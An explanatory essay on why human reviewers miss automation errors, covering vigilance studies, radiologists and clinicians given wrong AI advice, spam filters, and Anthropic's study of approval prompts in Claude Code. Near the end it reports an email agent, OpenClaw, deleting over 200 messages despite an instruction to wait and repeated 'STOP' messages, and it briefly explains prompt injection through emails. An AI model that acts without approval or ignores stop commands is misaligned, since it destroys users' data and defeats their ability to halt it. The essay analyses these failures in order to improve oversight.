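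Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the neutral reviewer stops paying attention to half of the outputs and approves that half without reading it. Her catch rate halves to 42% and her false correction rate to 8%. The formula gives her a d′ of about 1.2 and a stricter criterion, even though she judges the outputs she does read just as she did before. When a 2022 reanalysis of a large vigilance study allowed for such lapses, it found evidence of lapses rather than of a loss of sensitivity.

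Part of the vigilance decrement may be the prevalence effect developing gradually. After analysing 30 studies, A. Craig argued in 1978 that people start a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and respond less as they learn how few there are. If he is right, changing what a reviewer expects to find would help her more than a break.

In the flight simulator, participants who had only one job noticed failures easily, so the others most likely missed them because they weren't looking. Taking away one of their other tasks probably would have helped them, but a clearer display of each malfunction might not have helped much. Neither sensitivity nor criterion explains the result very well.

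### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. In its manual setting, it asks the user for permission as it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

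Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. But most requests are harmless and should be approved. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some things carefully. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a user can reject a safe plan simply because she wants something else.

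An approval rate can't show how many dangerous requests got through unless someone knows which ones were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

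The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 that it let through. If they had done equally well reviewing commands after the automated check, they would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

These results are much stronger evidence than the 97%, because the testers should have refused every planted command. We still can't tell whether they had poor sensitivity or a strict criterion, since Anthropic doesn't say how often they refused harmless requests. Their d′ was only about 0.8 if they refused 3% of those, but about 2 if they refused one in 1,000. In the second case, they were as sensitive as the imaginary reviewer but extremely reluctant to object. The commands were clearly dangerous, though, so the simplest explanation is that most testers didn't read them.

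Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. All three effects could have contributed to the fall. By the later requests, time had passed, testers had learned from dozens of harmless requests that danger was rare, and the agent had behaved predictably while they had coding to do. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the vendor randomised the timing, the testers who reached 50 requests may have included a larger share of people who click quickly.

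Testers may also have been careless because they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic tried to address this by examining real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is consistent with the test results, but users had chosen their own settings, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing different work.

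According to Anthropic, 62% of users had already, at some point, either turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Reviewers who never see a request can't catch a mistake in it, however attentive they are. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Limiting review to dangerous operations gives people fewer requests to read and more reason to expect trouble.

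### From the clock face to the clinical note

A double step on Mackworth's clock was gone in a moment, whereas an invented examination stays in the note for the doctor to check. This difference may matter a great deal, because Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over time when signals stay in view, according to *The vigilance decrement*. The half-hour limit on attention that people often quote in discussions of oversight therefore applies much better to someone watching an agent act in real time than to someone reading a draft.

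The baggage experiment is a closer match because its observers also decided when to stop looking. But they knew what a tool looked like, and a doctor can't pick out an invented sentence by its appearance. Her memory of the consultation should make her better at recognizing errors, but the studies of radiologists suggest that it won't necessarily make her more willing to search for them.

None of these experiments shows how often a doctor would catch errors. Laboratory tasks are usually short and repetitive, and a participant who misses a signal harms no one. A doctor may also read a draft to remind herself what to do next, and follow its meaning without asking whether each statement is true.

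The flight simulator study may be the best guide to the situation of a doctor who approves notes between appointments, even though it involved no reading. She also has patients waiting and results to look up, much as the participants had an aircraft to steer. An auditor who sets aside an hour to check a pile of notes is more like the people who only had to monitor.

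## Why people accept wrong outputs they have looked at

Suppose a software scribe's draft says that a patient takes 50 mg of a blood-pressure drug every day, but the pharmacy's list says 25 mg. Dr Lee signs the draft without opening the list. Dr Shah opens the list and sees the lower figure, but signs anyway, wrongly assuming that the software recorded a new dose the patient mentioned. Both doctors approve the same error, but a rule that made everyone open the list would help only Dr Lee, because Dr Shah already opened it.

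Dr Lee is complacent if drafts are wrong often enough, and doses matter enough, that she should have checked. Dr Shah shows automation bias because he trusted the draft more than was justified, given the list and his own memory of the consultation. Their signed notes are identical, so telling the two failings apart requires knowing what each doctor looked at.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. People can look straight at a figure that contradicts the machine's output without taking it in. If Dr Shah was thinking about his next patient when he read "25 mg", he hardly used the evidence in front of him. The paper also concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

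In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated automation bias from complacency by testing for the first with wrong advice from the machine and for the second with missing advice.

The distinction between complacency and automation bias is less clear when people treat missing advice as reassurance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. A reader who searches an unmarked area less carefully is complacent, but one who sees a faint shadow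 there and dismisses it because the AI didn't mark it shows automation bias.

### Why a wrong answer is persuasive

Reviewers usually see a draft before they have formed their own view. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency for a starting figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before making their own.

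A doctor who writes a note from scratch asks herself what the patient said, but when she reviews a draft, she is more likely to ask whether it is acceptable, which is an easier test to pass. If the patient described moderate chest pain and the draft says "mild", she may accept the word as near enough, although she would not have chosen it herself.

People can become more certain without seeing anything new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms, then reassessed them with AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Advice is useful when it leads someone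 to look again at an overlooked spot, but becoming more confident only because they trust the AI does not improve the check.

Good writing can also lead people to accept a wrong output. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These are often fair signs when a person wrote the text, but an AI scribe's invented examination reads just like a real one. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

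Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. A reviewer can accept an output with one click, but rejecting it may mean finding the source, writing a correction and explaining the decision to a supervisor. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

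The same pressures apply to advice from people. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and said it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

### When deferring is reasonable

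A machine's past record is evidence in its favour. Suppose that 2% of an AI scribe's statements about doses are wrong. The doctor's memory contradicts 80% of the wrong statements and, because she sometimes misremembers, 4% of the correct ones.

In 10,000 such statements, her memory would conflict with 160 of the 200 wrong ones and 392 of the 9,800 right ones. The scribe would be wrong in only 29% of these conflicts. If she couldn't check further and wanted only to minimize mistakes, she should leave the draft alone. If the scribe got 10% of doses wrong, the same memory would be right in 69% of conflicts, and she should overrule the draft.

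This conclusion can change when a missed error does more harm than a false correction. Her memory is 20 times as likely to contradict a wrong statement as a right one. By the rule in the previous section, if the error rate is 2% and the two mistakes do equal harm, that ratio must be at least 49 to justify a correction. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, the ratio only has to be 4.9, so she should change the dose even though she is probably the one who is mistaken.

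Now suppose the doctor has a recording of the consultation that contradicts 95% of the draft's wrong statements but only one in 1,000 of its right ones. When the recording disagrees with the draft, the draft is wrong about 95% of the time. If she still sided with the draft, she would be showing automation bias, unless she had some other reason to doubt the recording.

A doctor can often check further, which is usually better than guessing whether her memory or the statement is right. In this example, her memory conflicts with about one statement in 18, so looking up only those doses would take far less time than looking up all of them.

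The machine's record is also a good guide only to similar cases. A scribe that gets 98% of all sentences right may do much worse with unfamiliar drug names. A short run of successes is weak evidence, since a system that errs 10% of the time will give ten right answers in a row about 35% of the time.

### Radiologists who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) used ten correct answers in a row to make a supposed AI system look credible. According to Sánchez, they told 27 radiologists that the system's suggestions came from a newly developed product, but the researchers had invented them. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

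| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. All three groups did almost equally well when the advice was right, so a hospital that measured performance only on those cases could not have told which radiologists were able to reject wrong advice.

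The inexperienced radiologists didn't simply copy the machine. They departed from right advice about 20% of the time, which is about as often as they reached the right answer when the advice was wrong. (They may have rejected wrong advice more often than that and then chosen another wrong category.)

The experiment probably overstates the harm in ordinary screening. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use should make. The radiologists also saw ten right answers first, which a system with that error rate would give only about 3% of the time, so they had good reason to think it better than it was. Because the experiment compared ratings made with right advic​e to ratings made with wrong advice, some of the gap may come from right advice helping, and we can't tell how well the same radiologists would have rated the images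 alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group was tiny, so this is weak evidence that expertise can protect people completely.

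People who agree with a wrong output aren't always deferring to it, so studies need unaided readings for comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By a similar rule, 23 of the 30 aided readings by inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study would count as biased, because the readers expressed some suspicion of an aneurysm. But these readers were also suspicious in 11 of 30 readings without AI, so the AI's false findings can account for only about 12 of the 23.

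### Wrong advice from language models

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation generated by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points.

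Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, or about 16%. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds for each case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers from this group as rejections. Without those answers, the figures are 52% and 13%. Participants had a d′ of about 1, half that of the imaginary reviewer in the previous section.

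Despite this poor catch rate, the participants made the right choice in 66% of cases, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in 48%. If the system were rarely wrong, participants with the same rates would spoil more recommendations than they fixed, as in the thousand-draft example.

Participants seemed to sense errors more often than they acted on them. Before learning the answer, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, on a seven-point scale. These are averages, so they don't show that the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it anyway.

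Each series began with four correct recommendations. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it, fewer than the average for wrong recommendations. This suggests that a short run of successes is not enough to make people defer, though the fifth case may have been easier.

Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their qualifications. Most were nurses, whose work includes assessment and triage. The study was not meant to test whether they could diagnose patients on their own. The result is a warning about accepting advice, but it is a poor estimate of how often doctors would accept a wrong diagnosis.

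*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether wrong advice from a model would mislead physicians even when they could choose whether to consult it. According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received unmodified suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The course therefore didn't remove the harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm because there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

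Distrust can also lead to errors. Sánchez also describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, but GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The researchers suggested that physicians might have asked poor questions, anchored on their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, though they didn't test these explanations. A hospital that taught its doctors only to be suspicious might reduce automation bias but lead them to reject even more good advice.

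Evidence doesn't help a reviewer who misreads it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident.

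Some people ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, while others produced evidence of it and misinterpreted it. Asking people whether they had checked the work would therefore reveal little, because many who missed the defect had done so. A hidden defect doesn't alert people the way an obvious error can. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that a citation to an article that didn't exist had "snapped me out of it".

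### Call workers who overruled wrong scores

People don't always follow a wrong output, and some of the best evidence of this comes from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answered calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decided which reports the county should investigate. To help them decide, they had a computer score that estimated the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong inputs, so some scores were wrong. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

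The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. They could apparently tell, at least some of the time, which scores deserved less weight.

The call workers had information that didn't depend on the score. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. If the fault made the software leave out a family's history, a worker could still find that history and question the low score. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had the image but no second source that could settle a doubtful case. A doctor checking a scribe's draft is more like the call workers, because she was at the consultation.

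Other differences probably helped. The score was a single number, so it gave the workers no account of the family to anchor on. They had also screened calls before they had the tool, so they knew how to do the job without it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't assign the errors at random, because they were studying an accident. A fault in the inputs may also be easier to notice than a bad prediction from correct inputs. Although the workers were less likely to follow a wrong score, they may still have followed many of them. The study is still good evidence against the idea that people always defer, since real families were involved and the workers didn't know anyone was testing them.

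*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 reported favourable results, such as better performance, time savings or user acceptance. Since AI advice is usually right in practice, people can benefit from it overall while still accepting many of its mistakes. But only 11 of the studies dealt with administration or documentation, and most measured short-term results, so they provide little evidence about what happens to people who use the same system for years.

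### What happens to a reviewer's skill

Later reviewers may lack the experience that the call workers gained before they had the tool. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they rarely used, but Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss among doctors working with AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to spot adenomas during colonoscopies. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

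The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided procedures (226 of 795) before the AI software was introduced and 22.4% of unaided procedures (145 of 648) afterwards. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

This was an observational study, so the software may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection. The patients who had the later unaided procedures may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have been falling anyway. The endoscopists may also have kept all their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to having help, a habit that a reminder or a few weeks without the software might reverse. The study didn't follow them long enough to tell.

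The fall also has to be weighed against the software's benefits. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A clinic that gained 9 percentage points with the software on and lost 6 with it off would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software in more than 40% of procedures. This is only a rough guide because it combines results from different places. The loss would matter most when the software was unavailable or missed an adenoma that the endoscopist would once have seen.

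Mitchell and colleagues predict a broader loss among people who oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement. They argue in an August 2026 paper that oversight "degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect experts to lose skills they no longer use, and they warn that beginners may never acquire them. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on human feedback that has become less careful.

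They support this with earlier research on automation, studies of critical thinking among AI users, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. They also cite programmers who feel distant from code they have to review. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person similarly described their own coding skills as "getting rusty".

This evidence makes the prediction plausible but doesn't measure lost oversight. Someone who feels rusty can still catch an agent's mistakes, and brain activity during essay writing is a very indirect guide to whether someone would notice a deleted file. Even the colonoscopy study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they corrected the software. A direct test would put known errors into an agent's work, measure how many its overseers caught, and repeat this months later with the same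 people and a comparison group that had kept doing the work by hand.

If such a loss is real, it would also make deferring more reasonable. The doctor's memory in the earlier example was 20 times as likely to contradict a wrong dose as a right one, and she needed a ratio of 4.9 to justify a correction when the stakes were high. If she listened less closely because the scribe was taking the notes, and the ratio fell to 4, she would do better to leave the draft alone. Deferring would then no longer be automation bias, but she would miss every error that only her memory could have revealed.

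## Email: filters that hide their mistakes and agents that act on the inbox

A spam filter scores how likely each incoming message is to be spam, using clues such as the sender's record, the links and the wording. Messages that score above a threshold go to the junk folder, and the rest go to the inbox. A user who disagrees can click a button. *The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (Somanchi, 2015), a post on Google's Gmail blog, explains that clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam" also train the filter for later messages.

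Lowering the threshold catches more spam but misfiles more good messages. Suppose a user receives 1,000 good messages and 4,020 spam messages in a month. With a threshold of 90 out of 100, the filter catches 4,000 of the spam messages and misfiles one good message, or 0.1%. If the provider lowers the threshold to 80, the filter catches 15 more spam messages but misfiles three more good ones. The user sees the spam in her inbox fall from 20 messages to 5 and may well think the filter has improved. Unless she checks the junk folder, she won't see that it now holds four good messages instead of one.

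### One good message among 4,001

At the original threshold, the junk folder collects 4,001 messages in the month, and one of them is good. Reading every subject line at two seconds each would take her two hours and 13 minutes, and she might still miss the good message. In the baggage-screening experiment, people missed 30% of the tools when one picture in 100 contained one, and good messages in this folder are about 40 times rarer than that. She would be more likely to notice the message if she recognized the sender's name.

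Most people would reasonably decide that checking their spam folder isn't worth two hours. Jackson (2007) writes in *How our spam filter works* that as an early Gmail user, before he became its product manager, he found no good mail in his spam folder and "eventually just stopped looking there". He adds that the filter was still working as well for him more than three years later. By then he had Gmail's overall statistics, but an ordinary user who has stopped looking has no way to know whether the filter still works as well.

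People do check the junk folder when an email they expect, such as a confirmation code, hasn't arrived. They can then find it by searching for the sender's name instead of reading 4,001 subject lines. But this doesn't help them find messages they aren't expecting, such as a surprise job offer or a letter from an old friend, and those may be the ones that matter most.

Unseen mistakes also distort the filter's training. Suppose that each month 20 spam messages reach a user's inbox and one good message goes to her junk folder. She reports half of the spam, but finds and reports only one in five of the misfiled messages. In five months she sends 50 reports of missed spam and one report of a misfiled message, although the true ratio of those errors is 20 to 1. If engineers set the threshold by the balance of complaints, they would make the filter too strict. And if the training treats every message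 left in the junk folder as spam, the good messages she never found become examples of what to block.

Providers have other ways to learn about these mistakes. Somanchi was announcing tools that show high-volume senders, such as banks and airlines, their delivery errors and how often users report their mail as spam. An airline with a million customers will notice if its tickets stop arriving, but the old friend will probably assume that the recipient didn't want to reply.

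### How much good mail goes missing

Somanchi reported that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in Gmail's spam folder and that spam made up under 0.1% of the average inbox. These figures come from Google and are more than ten years old, and Somanchi didn't explain in the post how Google counted misfiled messages that no user had reported.

More recent claims from providers tend to concern the other error, missed threats. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats between February and April 2026 than the next-best email gateway it compared. The post does not report how often Defender wrongly stopped good messages. The comparison is therefore incomplete, because a filter that blocked all mail would miss no threats.

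Independent testers count both the spam a filter misses and the good mail it blocks. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) tested products that add to the filtering in Microsoft 365, so it had to record what Microsoft's basic filter did by itself. In 17 days in May 2026, that filter stopped 25,502 of 25,610 spam messages. It also put 5 of 376 good messages in the junk folder, or 1.3%. At that rate, someone who receives 1,000 good messages a month would have about 13 sent to junk. But with only five errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. Virus Bulletin warns that the result depends on its configuration and mix of mail, and that nobody should use it to draw conclusions about Microsoft 365 in general.

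The results were better in a larger test that covered the same period. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports that nine of eleven products misfiled none of 1,177 good messages, while the other two misfiled 2 and 39. Even a filter that misfiles one good message in 1,000 would still have a 31% chance of completing this test without an error. Results also change between tests. Coro Email Security, one of the nine, had misfiled 0.38% of good messages in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), published in December.

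Răileanu and Luca rank the products by taking the percentage of spam that each one catches and subtracting five times the percentage of good mail that it misfiles (newsletters count for less). Because the formula uses percentages and the test contained about 83 times as much spam as good mail, one misfiled message lowered a product's score as much as about 410 missed spam messages. Under the same formula, one misfiled message in the invented month would count as much as 20 missed spam messages, because spam outnumbers good mail there by only four to one. Lowering the threshold to 80 would then reduce the score, since it would misfile three good messages to stop 15 spam messages.

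### Mail that only an administrator can release

The junk folder holds only part of what a filter stops. Filters refuse some messages before delivery and hold others in quarantine, a separate store from which a user or an administrator can release them. In one configuration that Virus Bulletin tested, only about 30% of the stopped spam went to the junk folder, so a user who checked only that folder would have missed most of what the filter stopped. The system refused nearly half of the spam outright and quarantined the rest.

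The harm from misfiling a good message depends on where it ends up, and SE Labs' *Email Security Services* (2024), another independent test, sets its penalties accordingly. A service earns 10 points for delivering a good message to the inbox. It loses 5 for putting one in the junk folder, 6 for a quarantine that the user can open, and 10 for a quarantine that only an administrator can open, the same penalty as for blocking the message completely. Google's business email service scored 80% for its handling of good mail. A service that sent one good message in ten to the administrator's quarantine and the rest to the inbox would get the same score, so 80% doesn't necessarily mean that Google misfiled a fifth of the messages.

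Administrators are in a weak position to review this mail. An administrator can see a supplier's invoice for 40 office chairs in quarantine but doesn't know whether the recipient ordered them. The recipient knows, but she may not know that the invoice is in quarantine. The administrator can't check with recipients about hundreds of messages a day.

An administrator can also do damage by releasing the wrong message. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing email with the subject "Emailing: Customer PO", which asked the recipient to process a purchase order. It probably came from a hijacked Microsoft 365 account, and it passed the standard checks on the sender's identity. The harmful link was inside an attached Word document. An administrator who checked the sender and read the short, businesslike text would have had little reason to hold the email back.

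In February 2026 administrators had the opposite problem when a new Microsoft rule for detecting suspicious links began to treat legitimate links as phishing. Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations, quarantined the messages containing them. Microsoft said it had changed its criteria because spammers had become better at avoiding detection, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026). The error affected thousands of legitimate links and lasted from 5 to 12 February, according to the news report *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). Microsoft's service alert for the incident, *EX1227432* (2026), marks the service as restored on the 12th.

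An administrator who spotted the mistake on the first day couldn't necessarily correct it. IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?* reports that some of Microsoft's "high confidence phish" verdicts can override an organisation's list of allowed senders and links. Those administrators were nominally reviewers, but the share of mistakes they caught and corrected depended as much on Microsoft's settings as on their own attention.

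Large failures like this one at least get noticed, because thousands of people complain at once. A Gmail failure in January 2026 was even easier to see. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports that spam checks failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes, and that affected users saw a banner saying Gmail hadn't scanned their messages for spam. This comes close to Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems fail obviously. When a filter misfiles one good message a month, the user sees no banner and the provider records no incident.

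### Sorting and summarising

Newer tools do more than separate good mail from bad. Microsoft is adding a Promotions folder to Outlook that will move newsletters and offers out of the main inbox by default once it is generally available. Mistakes here should do less harm than in a spam filter, because the folder sits at the top level of the mailbox and people may browse it for bargains. But a school newsletter announcing the date of a parents' evening could still go unread there until after the event.

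Machine learning also makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that in May 2025 a model in Exchange Online flagged messages from Gmail, one of the world's largest email services, as spam.

When employees report a suspicious message, Microsoft's Alert Triage Agent uses a language model to classify the report, close false alarms and pass real threats to a security analyst. Microsoft claims that analysts who use it identify 6.5 times as many malicious alerts and that the accuracy of their verdicts improves by 77%. Its post doesn't give the analysts' initial accuracy or the number of real threats that the agent closed as false alarms. Whether an employee's correct report of an attack reaches an analyst may therefore depend on a second nearly automated system.

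Microsoft also offers analysts a tool that summarises the detection data for an email, again without publishing an error rate. Summaries of ordinary emails, like medical notes, can mislead by leaving things out. Suppose a landlord writes that the rent will go up in March unless the tenant signs a new lease by 10 January, and the summary reads "Rent will go up in March". Nothing in the summary is false, but the tenant can't see that a deadline is missing, and she has no memory of a conversation to compare it with. In the evaluation of clinical summaries described earlier, omissions were more than ten times as common as inventions, although email may differ.

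Checking a summary is much easier than searching a junk folder, because the original message is one click away. But a person who opens every message to check its summary saves no time. She is likely to open the ones whose summaries sound important, and a summary that leaves out a deadline is less likely to sound important.

### The agent in Summer Yue's inbox

An email agent can do more than sort or summarize messages. It can search a mailbox, decide what to do, and then delete, archive or send mail by itself, so it can do far more damage if it goes wrong. The best-known case so far happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on making AI systems do what people intend as the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

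Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini at home and could message from her phone. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the first thing OpenClaw's website offers is that it "Clears your inbox". After it had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, she used it on her real one. In posts on X quoted by Willison (2026), she says she asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

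The agent began to delete mail. Willison also describes a screenshot Yue posted of the conversation, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. A note attached to one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of messages to keep. Another was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone.

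Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. She shut down the programs running the agent there. It had deleted more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

Her explanation is that the real inbox was too big. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the user's instructions as well as the emails. When it fills up, the software condenses the older text to make room, a step known as compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which loses some detail. Yue said that her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, so the agent still had the task of clearing up the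 inbox but not the condition attached to it.

This explanation may be incomplete. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, points out that nobody has independently confirmed that compaction caused the loss. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply to someone who suspected that her settings told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted every such instruction she could find beforehand but might have missed one. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

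### Asking an agent to wait and making it wait

Yue's condition was a sentence in a chat, so it worked only as long as it stayed in the model's context and the model acted on it. If the mail service had instead given the agent an access key that allowed it to read messages but not delete them, the service would have refused every delete command, whether compaction, a leftover line in a settings file or something else had led the agent to send it.

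Afterwards the agent apologised and added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of this file survive compaction, so the new rule is safer than the earlier instruction. A lock on deletion would be safer still, because the rule works only if the model reads and follows it.

The same difference applies to stopping the agent. Yue's messages reached it through the chat, so they too depended on the model's response, while shutting down the programs did not. According to commenters cited by Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw has a built-in command that stops it when the user sends only the word "stop". If so, none of Yue's messages triggered it, because each contained other words. A large stop button would have served her better, since a person watching her mail disappear shouldn't have to remember the exact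 wording.

Enforced permissions also protect against instructions from strangers. An email that the agent reads could include a command, such as to forward all bank statements to a certain address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Tom's Hardware's readers warned Yue about it. An agent told to ignore such commands may still follow them, but it can't forward the statements if it has no permission to send mail.

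But permissions don't determine whether an action is right in a particular case. An agent needs the right to delete in order to clear an inbox, and that right lets it delete a wedding invitation as easily as an expired voucher. Somebody still has to check which messages it has chosen.

### A toy inbox and a real one

Yue had come to trust the agent after it behaved well for weeks. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives much the same account. Small tests give weak evidence for two reasons, and a longer test addresses only one of them.

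If an agent makes 300 suggestions in a test inbox and all of them are good, its error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because an agent with that error rate would make no mistakes in 300 suggestions about one time in 20. In a real inbox of 20,000 messages, a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong suggestions. A test of 3,000 suggestions with no mistakes would lower that upper limit to about 20.

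If Yue's explanation is right, she would have needed to test the agent on a copy of her full inbox to find the problem. The toy inbox was too small to fill the context window, so the agent could have kept sorting it correctly without losing her instruction, however long she ran the test. Engineers routinely test bridges and databases under at least the load they expect. An ordinary user is much less likely to think of doing this, because sorting a small inbox and sorting a large one look like the same task.

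### What the person can undo

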